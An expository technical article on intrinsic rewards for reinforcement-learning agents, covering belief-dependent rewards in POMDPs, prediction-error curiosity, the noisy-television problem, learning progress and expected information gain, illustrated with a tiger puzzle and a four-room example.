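# Curiosity, information gain and empowerment as rewards on an agent's own beliefs

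## Rewards defined on what an agent believes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs or robots that act in an environment and receive a number, called a reward, after each action. They learn to maximise their total reward over time. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself, often from its own predictions and uncertainties. A curious agent, in this technical sense, is rewarded when something surprises it or when it learns something. An agent that maximises empowerment is rewarded for being in situations where its actions most affect what it will later observe. Engineers use intrinsic rewards to make robots and programs explore, and neuroscientists use them to model exploration and play in animals.

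Researchers disagree about whether exploration needs a reward of its own. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two views. In the standard view, the objective is extrinsic reward, a function of the agent's state and action, and curiosity is a means of getting more of it later. In the other, the objective is to explore, and food and water matter because they let the animal continue. Both views predict that animals will eat and explore, so casual observation of behaviour can't distinguish them. It helps to specify exactly what each kind of reward depends on.

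### Hidden states and beliefs

Kaelbling et al. (1998) use a small puzzle to show how an agent can act sensibly without seeing everything that matters. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Here the state of the world is the side the tiger is on. The agent never sees the state; it gets only an observation, a sound from the left or from the right. The standard mathematical model of such a situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the reward.

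Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. It needs these probabilities rather than a single best guess because it should ask for directions when it is badly lost but not when it is nearly sure of its position. If the belief is computed correctly, further detail about earlier actions and observations would not help the agent choose what to do.

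Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one. Suppose the agent starts at 50:50 and hears the tiger on the left. It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of that sound in that state, which gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for "left" and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for "right". It then divides both numbers by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and arrives at 0.85 for "left". A second sound from the left would raise this to about 0.97, and a second sound from the right would bring it back to 0.5. Where actions can also change the state, the agent first works out where each state would have moved:

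b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief and b′ is the new one. T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and O is the probability of observing o in s′. Dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities in b′ add up to 1.

The agent's belief changed while the tiger stayed in place, so a reward that depends only on the tiger's position is the same whether the agent is ignorant or informed.

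### Rewards on states, observations and beliefs

A world-state reward, usually written r(s, a), depends on the true state and the action. The payments behind the doors are of this kind. An observation reward depends only on what the sensors report. For example, the agent might receive one unit for every sound from the left, wherever the tiger really is. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) point out in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* that an observation reward is trivial to recast as a world-state reward. The new reward for each state and action is the average of the observation reward over the observations that could follow, weighted by their probabilities.

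A belief-dependent reward is based on the agent's belief or on how that belief changes. For example, an agent might receive one unit of reward for being sure of the tiger's position, whichever side the tiger is on. Belief-dependent rewards are not quite the same as intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes internally. A robot that rewards itself for a full battery has an intrinsic reward, but that reward depends on the state of the world. Conversely, an employer could give a surveillance robot an external reward for keeping its uncertainty low.

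There is a simple formal test for whether a reward written on beliefs is really an ordinary one. An agent that doesn't know the state must plan with the reward it expects, and the expected value of an ordinary reward is an average weighted by the belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

This function is linear in the belief. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the left door is worth −100p + 10(1 − p), which is −45 at p = 0.5. Kaelbling et al. concede that the agent appears to be rewarded for "merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the formula gives the true expected reward and the agent cannot gain by wishful thinking. Conversely, a problem with a reward on beliefs is an ordinary POMDP when some r(s, a) makes the equation above hold for every belief and action (Molloy, 2026, *POMDPs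 with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*).

A reward based on entropy fails the test. The entropy of a belief, −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s), measures uncertainty in bits. With two states, "left" and "right", it is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 at 50:50. A reward of 1 minus the entropy is therefore 1 when the agent is certain of either state and 0 at 50:50. A linear function of the belief that equals 1 at both ends equals 1 everywhere in between, so no rewards assigned to the two states can reproduce the entropy-based reward.

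This test applies to the reward for each action, but it is easily misapplied to the value of a belief, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from there. In the tiger puzzle, the reward is linear in the belief but the value is not. With one action left, an agent that knows where the tiger is can expect 10, whichever side it is on. An agent at 50:50 does best to listen, and can expect −1. The value is therefore high at both ends and low in the middle, much like the entropy reward, although the agent gets no reward for certainty itself. With no fixed end to the game and later rewards slightly discounted, the best policy that Kaelbling et al. find for an agent starting at 50:50 is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. An agent with an ordinary reward will thus accept a penalty for information, sometimes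 several times in a row, because it acts to maximise value rather than immediate reward.

### POMDPs with belief-dependent rewards

*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the general framework for rewards that can't be written as a function of the current state and action. A ρ-POMDP keeps the states, actions, observations and Bayesian updating of a POMDP but replaces the reward r(s, a) with any function ρ(b, a) of belief and action. One of the paper's examples is finding out where a hidden object is. An agent can do this without ever seeing the object, by searching every place but one. Nothing about the object changes when the agent works out where it is, so a reward based only on the current state and action can't reflect that success.

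They also raise an objection to their own proposal, that perhaps information is always a means to something else, and a properly specified problem would reward that instead. Medical diagnosis fits this view, since one can reward a correct final answer. They reply that someone who sends a robot to survey unknown ground often doesn't know what it will find or how anyone will use the information, and has deliberately separated gathering it from using it. That seems a good reason for an engineer to specify a belief-dependent reward. It is a weaker reason to think that an animal has one, because for animals information may well always be a means to something else.

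The framework covers much more than entropy. Thomas and colleagues describe an agent that monitors a museum and receives reward only when the probability it assigns to a visitor being in any one location exceeds a fixed threshold. They also allow the reward to depend on the beliefs before and after an action, ρ(b, a, b′), which is the natural form for a reward on learning. Molloy notes that the sign can be reversed for covert or privacy-preserving control, where the aim is to raise uncertainty about the state. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of active localisation, in which a robot tries to find out where it is, with no particular destination.

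A reward that fails the linearity test cannot be written as an r(s, a) on the same states and actions, but it may still be translatable if the states are defined differently. Araya-López and colleagues mention making the whole history part of the state, but they reject this because the number of states explodes.

### Hidden state, rules and consequences

In the basic ρ-POMDP, the agent is unsure about the state but knows how the world works. Curious agents often don't know the rules either. An unknown rule can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes, but the fact that it never changes can greatly affect how long the agent has something to learn. In the tiger puzzle, opening a door moves the tiger to a random side, so an agent rewarded for knowing where the tiger is has to start again after every door. An agent rewarded for knowing how reliable its hearing is would have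 nothing left to learn after enough trials, because that reliability stays the same.

A reward can also depend on what an agent predicts would follow from each available action. Empowerment, for example, is higher where the agent's actions can lead to many different outcomes than where they all lead to the same one, even if the agent knows the state and the rules perfectly.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) combines an agent's beliefs and predictions in one object, the complete posterior. For each sequence of actions the agent is considering, this is a joint probability distribution over future sensor values, past and future environment states, and the parameters representing the unknown rules, given everything the agent has sensed and done so far. It splits into two factors. The first is the agent's belief about past states and rules,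 which it updates with every observation. The second is a prediction of what would follow from each action if a given state and set of rules were the true ones. These conditional predictions stay the same as the agent learns, but the weights it gives them change.

Biehl and colleagues define an intrinsic motivation as a function that takes the agent's whole set of complete posteriors and one sequence of actions and returns a number. The agent can then choose the sequence with the highest number. Different motivations depend on different parts of the posterior. Knowledge seeking, their name for maximising information gain about the rules, needs the distribution over parameters. Empowerment needs the predicted sensor values for alternative sequences of actions. These differences matter for agents that use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one possible world at random from their belief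 and planning as if it were the true one. Biehl and colleagues observe that such agents can't use motivations that evaluate the belief about the rules, because they have temporarily replaced that belief with a single guess. They can still use motivations that depend only on predicted states and sensor values.

Biehl and colleagues call their condition necessary but not sufficient. It is not sufficient because the expected value of an ordinary reward on predicted states also meets it, being a function of the posterior and the actions. The condition may also be slightly too narrow, because it assumes that the motivation depends on the past only through the model. A novelty reward based on how often the agent has visited a state meets the condition only if the model happens to retain those counts. They acknowledge that one could argue for direct dependence on memory, and leave a final definition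 open.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse planning infers an agent's reward from its actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, used it to model how people interpret figures moving through simple mazes. The observer starts with a list of candidate goals. For each goal, a planning model assigns a probability to every action, with better actions more probable and a parameter for how noisy the choices are. The observer multiplies the probability of the observed actions under each goal by the goal's prior probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as in the tiger example, with the goal as the hidden quantity. Baker and colleagues stress that the problem is ill-posed and that solving it requires strong prior assumptions about what agents might want.

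Later versions infer more than goals. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) distinguishes inverse planning from inverse reinforcement learning because inverse planning also models the computations behind a choice, which learning a reward function alone generally cannot recover. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers an agent's belief together with its goal. But the goal defines a reward on state and action, so the belief can explain where the agent looks for something but cannot be the goal itself. The maze models of Baker and colleagues are even more restrictive because they assume that the agent sees its whole environment and so has nothing to learn about it.

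Because of the rescaling, some candidate always ranks first, even if every candidate on the list is wrong. Imagine an agent that knows an object is in one of five boxes. It opens four, finds them empty, and leaves. If it wanted to know where the object was, it has finished. An observer whose list contains only states of the world has to explain the behaviour differently, perhaps by saying that the agent wanted to reach the fourth box, or that it wanted the object and then changed its mind. Baker and colleagues found fixed target states too inflexible, so they allow goals to change. A model with enough changes of goal could fit almost any behaviour of this sort, but it would predict badly the next time someone hid the object.

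Adding beliefs to the list creates the opposite risk, that of mistaking an ordinary agent for one rewarded for certainty. Both would listen in front of the tiger's doors, and an observer could hardly tell them apart until the ordinary agent was sure enough to open one. An agent that cared only about certainty would leave both doors shut, because opening either places the tiger behind a random door and returns the agent's belief to 50:50.

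### The four-room example

A slightly larger example lets us compare several objectives. An agent in a four-room building picks one room for each block of 20 steps.

| Room | What happens there | What the agent knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Noise room | At each step a screen shows one of 8 symbols, all equally likely | The symbols are random and its actions have no effect on them |
| Coin room | At each step a coin lands heads or tails | The probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the two are equally likely |
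| Lever room | There are four levers and four lamps | Each lever lights its own lamp, and the agent knows which |
| Pay room | Every step pays 1 unit of reward | The payment is the same whatever it does |

The coin room always holds the same coin, and the coin's bias is the only rule of this world that the agent doesn't know. The agent also doesn't know which symbol the screen will show next, but seeing it doesn't help the agent predict the one after. In the lever room, the agent can choose what it will see next but has nothing to discover. Only the pay room offers an ordinary task reward. An observer can see which room the agent enters for each block, but not the agent's beliefs or reward.

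## Prediction-error curiosity

The simplest reward based on a world model is the size of the agent's prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe after its next action, acts, and compares the prediction with the actual observation. It then trains its model on that observation, so the same event produces a smaller error and a smaller reward next time. Once a place has become predictable, the agent gets more reward by going elsewhere.

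The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published this idea in 1991. One obvious weakness is that some things never become predictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both this problem and the first proposed fix, a reward for reducing prediction error, to the same year.

### Three ways to measure the error

Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

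r = −log₂ p(o′ | o, a)

Here o is the current observation, a is the action and o′ is the next observation. An outcome with a predicted probability of one half gives a reward of 1 bit, and one with a predicted probability of one eighth gives 3 bits.

Programs that work with images usually predict a single next image, or a list of numbers describing it, and use the squared distance between prediction and result as the reward. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) derive this from the formula above. They assume the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, so squared error and surprise differ only by a constant factor and an added constant. They also show that using surprise to measure learning requires assuming that nothing in the world happens by chance. The information an observation gives about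 the true rules is, on average, log p(o′) under the true rules minus log p(o′) under the agent's model. Surprise keeps only the second term, and the first term is zero when nothing happens by chance.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, objected to predicting raw images. An agent watching leaves in a breeze will never predict where each leaf goes, and the leaves don't affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts:

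- An encoder turns each image s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features.
- An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and estimates which action the agent took between them. Training the encoder for this task gives it a reason to keep whatever the agent's actions change, and no reason to keep anything else.
- A forward model predicts the next features, φ̂(s′), from the current features and the action.

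The forward model's error is the reward, with η setting its scale:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out that ICM trains the encoder only on the inverse model's errors. An encoder that also learned from the forward model's errors could reduce those errors by discarding whatever was hard to predict, including things the agent had not yet learned.

Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, doesn't predict the future at all. A neural network with random weights that never change turns each observation x into numbers f(x). A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has met so far. The reward is the second network's error:

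r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error should be large for unfamiliar observations. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

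ICM measures surprise within the features its encoder keeps, while RND is closer to measuring novelty. The target that RND predicts is fully determined by the current observation, so the error mostly reflects how many similar observations came before. RND rewards an agent for entering a new corridor even if the agent could have predicted every detail, but gives almost no reward for tossing a familiar coin, however it lands. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) treats RND as novelty detection, while Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, group it with curiosity because it rewards prediction error. Counting visits would measure novelty more directly, for instance with a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, but an agent that sees through a camera hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice.

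### How the reward depends on the model

In the coin room, the reward for seeing tails changes as the agent's model changes. Tails gives a reward of 1 bit on the first toss, when the agent considers both outcomes equally likely. If the first toss lands heads, the agent's predicted probability of tails drops to 0.18, and tails on the second toss gives 2.47 bits. Once the agent is sure that the coin is biased towards heads, tails gives 3.32 bits.

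Surprise fails the linearity test, as the entropy reward did. An agent that is sure which way the coin is biased expects 0.469 bits of surprise from the next toss, whichever way that is, but an agent that considers both directions equally likely expects 1 bit.

Freezing the model removes this dependence. Suppose training stops once the agent has learned that the coin favours heads. From then on, the agent receives a reward of 0.15 bits for every head and 3.32 bits for every tail. This is an observation reward, so it can be recast as a reward on states and actions. An observer could fairly say that the agent is seeking tails.

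The predictions have to stay fixed, though, and freezing a network's weights doesn't always ensure that. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, compute rewards from a sequence model with frozen weights. The model takes the episode's whole history as input, so its predictions still improve as the history grows, and the reward still depends on something like a belief.

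A reward that keeps changing is also harder to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) distinguished two causes of change. The forward model has to improve for the method to work, but the features may also shift during training. Features from a fixed random network don't shift, and they worked surprisingly well. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) freeze everything that defines their reward for a window of time and then update it, so the reward function stays fixed within each window.

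### Surprise in the four rooms

The table gives the surprise that an agent with a correct Bayesian model can expect in each room, in bits.

| Room | First step | Each step in the long run | First block of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise room | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| Coin room | 1 | 0.469 | about 10.4 |
| Lever room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the coin room the expected surprise falls quickly, to 0.68 bits on the second toss and 0.59 on the third. It never reaches zero because even an agent that knows the bias can't predict when the less likely side will come up. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in general, expected surprise equals the information the agent gains about the unknown rules plus the randomness that would remain if it knew them. The two terms are 0.531 and 0.469 bits on the first toss, and 0 and 3 bits in the noise room.

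An agent that maximises surprise therefore chooses the noise room for every block. It knows from the start that the symbols there are random, but it still gets rewarded for their randomness. An observer who sees only its choices couldn't distinguish it from an agent with an ordinary reward for being in the noise room. The agent never visits the coin room, the only place where its reward would change with learning.

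An RND agent would behave differently, because the screen has only eight symbols and the noise room gives no reward once the second network has learned the right output for each.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark. Playing makes the display show digits and colours according to a random rule that the agent already knows. They prove that an agent maximising surprise always chooses the display, however little it discounts later rewards. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus makes the same choice if it plans over at least 64 steps. Both results describe optimal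 behaviour under the given reward, so better training wouldn't change them.

### The noisy television

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it. Pathak and colleagues ran an early test in 2017 in a nine-room maze in the video game Doom. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels did much worse than it had without the noise, while the ICM agent got a perfect score. But the noise filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so the agent could neither seek it out nor cause it. The experiment therefore tested whether ICM filters out noise, but not whether noise can draw the agent away.

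In a large-scale 2018 study, Burda and colleagues tested agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, but agents that also received a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with fixed random features and with features from an inverse model like ICM's, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

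ICM fails on the remote control because its inverse model is trained to infer which action the agent took. Pressing a button changes the picture, so a changed picture is good evidence of a press, and training pushes the encoder to keep the picture in its features. The forward model can't predict which channel will come next, so its error stays high. In the original noise room, the agent's actions don't affect the symbols, so an ideal ICM encoder would ignore the symbols. It would also ignore the coin, which the agent's actions don't affect either, even though the coin is the only thing in the building the agent could learn about.

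In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the effect of noise that the agent can trigger. They used MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley, and divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned random numbers in place of its true position and speed. The table shows the average percentage of bins that agents visited over five runs.

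| Reward | Without noise | With the noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse-model features, as in ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |

RND also did worse, even though its prediction task is deterministic. This is probably because the random numbers were different every time, unlike the eight symbols in the noise room, so the agent could keep producing new observations. Results for learning progress varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is weak evidence that it explores better. The collapse of the ICM-style reward is the stronger finding.

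When feedback is noisy, rewarding an agent for surprise can be worse than giving it no reward. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents to play Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden colour code from feedback on each guess. In the ordinary game, agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as agents rewarded directly for the task. The researchers then made the feedback unreliable by choosing one colour in each game and replacing it at random whenever it appeared in a guess. With this change, agents rewarded for surprise learned less about the code than agents guessing at random. The same happened in a second game, in which agents had to discover the effects of potions.

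Prediction error works well where there is little noise. In the 2018 study, Burda and colleagues gave agents no reward except prediction error, and those using inverse-model features outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, losing returns the player to an opening position that the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent has a reason to stay alive and collects points as a result. More recently, Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards by how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. Plain prediction error was among the best in Craftax, an open-ended game of gathering and crafting. An engineer with a mostly predictable simulator may have little reason to use anything more complicated.

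### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's repair was to reward the improvement in a prediction. After the agent has observed o′ and updated its model, it compares the new model with the old one on that same observation:

r = log₂ p(o′ | o, a; new model) − log₂ p(o′ | o, a; old model)

In the noise room the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. In the coin room, if the first toss lands heads, the update raises the model's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.82, and the agent receives 0.71 bits. The average reward shrinks with later tosses. An agent with this reward starts in the coin room, and by the end of one block it has almost no reward left to gain in any of the four rooms. An agent with an ordinary reward for watching coins would have a reason to stay in the coin room.

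*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, lists four defining ingredients of computational curiosity, including a reward derived from the system's own improvement. By that standard, an agent that watches static because it is unpredictable isn't curious.

The learning-progress reward has been hard to compute because the formula requires an old and a new model at every step, and a single observation barely changes a large neural network. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The amount of computation required was one reason for developing RND a year later.

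One method that uses fewer computing resources, γ-progress, dates from 2020. It keeps a second copy of the model, which lags behind the current one and serves as the old model. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of a simulated zebrafish, moves the copy's weights 1% of the way towards the current model's at each update. The reward is the copy's error minus the current model's error. It can be negative, as *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a fruit-fly study with the same main title, notes.

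Hou and colleagues replace the old model with a record of its mistakes. A second network learns, from stored examples, how large an error the previous version of the model would be expected to make for a given observation and action. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's actual error:

r = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

For static, both terms are large and roughly equal, so they cancel. The method needs one extra network and a store of past errors, which takes less computation than training a group of forward models. The authors call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem proves only that, under their assumptions about the noise, the reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the gain and one is zero exactly when the other is. A larger reward could still accompany a smaller gain.

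In their experiments, learning progress did worse than another method when there was no noise to avoid. In MountainCar without the noise action, it reached 76.5% of the bins, compared with 90.9% for the ICM-style reward. In a three-room 3D maze, it explored the most when the researchers added a wall of static or an action that triggered random pictures, but a novelty-based method did best in the plain maze.

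Other fixes keep the prediction error and try to correct for noise. One approach trains the model to estimate how noisy each outcome is and subtracts that estimate from the error. It did poorly in the MountainCar test, falling from 33.0% to 13.2%. Furutanpey and Dustdar combine an approximate visit count with a penalty for noisy transitions. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, add a novelty term to prediction error because the two have different weaknesses. Prediction error can keep an agent at a screen of static, and novelty can make it move on before it has learned anything. Their mixture explored better than ICM and RND in one simulated control task but wasn't uniformly better in another.

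A deeper limitation of learning progress is that it depends on the learner as well as the world. Suppose a short computer program generated the symbols in the noise room. An agent able to discover the program would make progress there, but an agent with a simpler model would make none and would leave, just as it would if the symbols were truly random. Rewarding progress also does not guarantee that an agent collects the most informative evidence. Schmidhuber's later version, compression progress, rewards an agent for how much each update to its model shortens a description of everything the agent has observed. Viteri and colleagues construct a small world with two buttons in which an agent can get the largest possible total of this reward and still miss evidence it would have found by acting differently.

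## Bayesian surprise and expected information gain

Prediction error and learning progress both score an agent's predictions. Measuring how much the agent's belief changes is a more direct way to reward learning. For this, the agent must keep an explicit belief about whatever it doesn't know, such as the bias of the coin, and update that belief by Bayes' rule.

Itti and Baldi called the size of the change Bayesian surprise. As *Novelty or Surprise?* explains, they measure it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the belief before an observation to the belief after it:

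Bayesian surprise = Σ b′(θ) log₂ [b′(θ) / b(θ)], summed over every θ

Here θ is one possible answer to the question the agent is trying to settle. The agent gave that answer probability b(θ) before the observation and b′(θ) after it. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio b′(θ)/b(θ) for each answer and averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. The result is zero if the belief stays the same and positive if it changes.

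Itti and Baldi illustrated how Bayesian surprise differs from ordinary surprise with a television showing static, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses as the snow-screen paradox. Static stays surprising in the ordinary sense for as long as someone watches. The first few frames may change the viewer's belief about what is on, but once the viewer is sure that it is static, further frames don't change that belief, so Bayesian surprise is zero. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* expresses the ordinary surprise of a single observation as the sum of its Bayesian surprise and a second term, which measures how improbable the observation remains under the agent's updated belief about its cause. The ordinary surprise of familiar static comes entirely from the second term.

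### Averaging over possible observations

An agent can compute the Bayesian surprise of an observation only after making it. To choose between actions in advance, it needs the expected information gain, which is the average surprise over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. Lindley introduced this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) for designing experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. According to *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018), Storck and colleagues were using it as an intrinsic reward for reinforcement learning by 1995.

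Written out, the average is

Σ p(o) Σ p(θ | o) log₂ [p(θ | o) / p(θ)]

where the first sum runs over observations and the second over answers. Bayes' rule says that p(θ | o) / p(θ) equals p(o | θ) / p(o), so we can replace one ratio with the other. The logarithm then splits into two terms, and the average becomes

expected information gain = H(O) − H(O | Θ)

This is the mutual information between the observation O and the unknown Θ. H(O) is the entropy of the agent's prediction, and H(O | Θ) is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew Θ. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(Θ) − H(Θ | O), which is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about Θ to fall. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) points out that information gain equals average Bayesian surprise for learners that perform exact Bayesian updates. The equality is only approximate for a neural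 network trained by small adjustments.

Known noise gives no reward because of the subtraction. In the noise room both terms are 3 bits, so the expected gain is zero. It is also zero in the lever room and the pay room, where both terms are zero.

### The coin room in full

Before the first toss, the agent's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew the coin's bias, the entropy would be 0.469 bits, so the expected information gain from the toss is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

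We can check this using the belief. If the toss lands heads, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the Bayesian surprise is

0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.531 bits

Tails would give the same amount by symmetry, so the average is also 0.531 bits.

The second toss is more revealing. The table assumes that the first landed heads, and gives all amounts in bits.

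| Second toss | Probability | Surprise | Bayesian surprise | Fall in the entropy of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.286 | 0.096 | 0.374 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 2.474 | 0.737 | −0.531 |
| Weighted average | | 0.680 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

Tails brings the belief back to 50:50. Over the two tosses, the agent has received 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 bits of Bayesian surprise, yet it knows no more about the coin than it did at the start. If its reward were the fall in entropy instead, it would have gained 0.531 bits and then lost them, for a total of zero.

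Since the two rewards have the same average, an agent that plans with a correct model and maximises expected reward will make the same choices under either. An observer who sees only which rooms it enters can't tell which reward it has. The rewards differ for individual results. Under Bayesian surprise, tails on the second toss is worth nearly eight times as much as heads, because it overturns a confident belief. An agent rewarded for falling entropy would gain reward from heads, which makes it more certain, and lose reward from tails.

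The two rewards can also differ on average if the agent's model is wrong. Suppose the coin is fair, which the agent's belief rules out. The numbers of heads and tails will repeatedly become equal, returning the belief to 50:50. Every departure and return adds at least 1.268 bits of Bayesian surprise, so the total grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The total fall in entropy can never exceed 1 bit, because the agent started with only 1 bit of entropy.

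Expected information gain fails the linearity test for the same reason the entropy-based reward does. It is zero when the agent is certain either way, but 0.531 bits when the agent is at 50:50.

### Planning for information

The action that teaches an agent most right now may not be the best one. An agent might have to walk down a familiar corridor to reach a room full of unfamiliar equipment. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how an agent should choose when it has several actions left. They define the curiosity Q-value of an action as the total information the agent can expect to gain if it takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

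q(h, a; n) = g(a | h) + average over o of [max over a′ of q(hao, a′; n − 1)]

Here h is the history so far, n is the number of actions left, and g(a | h) is the expected gain from action a alone. The history h followed by action a and observation o is written hao. In the corridor, g is zero but the second term is large.

Planning with an ordinary reward uses an equation of the same form. The equation works for information gain because information gain is additive in expectation, meaning that the gain an agent expects from two observations together equals the gain it expects from the first plus the average gain it then expects from the second. The gains it actually receives don't add up this way. After heads and then tails they sum to 1.268 bits, but the divergence between the agent's first belief and its last is zero. Sun and colleagues show the same effect with 1,000 draws from a distribution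 with three outcomes. The sum of the single-step gains rises steadily, while the divergence from the starting belief goes up and down. They conclude that an agent can treat information gain as an additive reward only when it is planning.

Exact planning quickly becomes impossible as an agent looks further ahead. With four actions and two possible observations at each step, an agent looking 20 steps ahead must consider about 10¹⁸ possible futures. Sun and colleagues therefore propose an approximation for worlds in which the agent can see the state but doesn't know the probabilities of moving between states. At each step, the agent treats its current expected gains as fixed rewards and its current estimates of the probabilities as correct. It solves this ordinary planning problem, takes one action, updates both the gains and the estimates, and plans again. If the agent can get from any state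 to any other, the ratio between the approximate and exact Q-values approaches 1 as it gains experience.

In this method, the agent plans at every step for a reward on states and actions, as it would with an ordinary reward, but this reward changes with each observation.

### Why the reward runs out

If the unknown never changes, the total gain an agent can expect from any series of observations is its initial entropy minus the entropy it expects to remain. With a fixed list of possible answers, entropy can't fall below zero, so the expected total can't exceed the initial entropy. In the coin room that limit is 1 bit. The expected gains from the first three tosses are 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits, and after 20 tosses the agent can expect to have less than 0.0001 bits left to learn.

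This doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the coin room. The remaining gain never reaches exactly zero, so an agent with no other reward and no costs would still prefer the coin room to the others by a tiny margin. Even a slight interest in the pay room would draw it away. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes BayesExp, an agent designed by Lattimore that explores while the best available information gain is above a threshold and otherwise pursues ordinary reward. The threshold falls over time, so the agent can resume exploring for smaller gains.

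In a world with a finite amount of fixed information, an agent can very nearly satisfy its desire for information, which makes lifelong exploration harder to explain by information gain. Moreno-Bote and colleagues include information gain among the main theories of intrinsic motivation, which they describe as a persistent objective, unlike drives such as thirst that an animal can satisfy.

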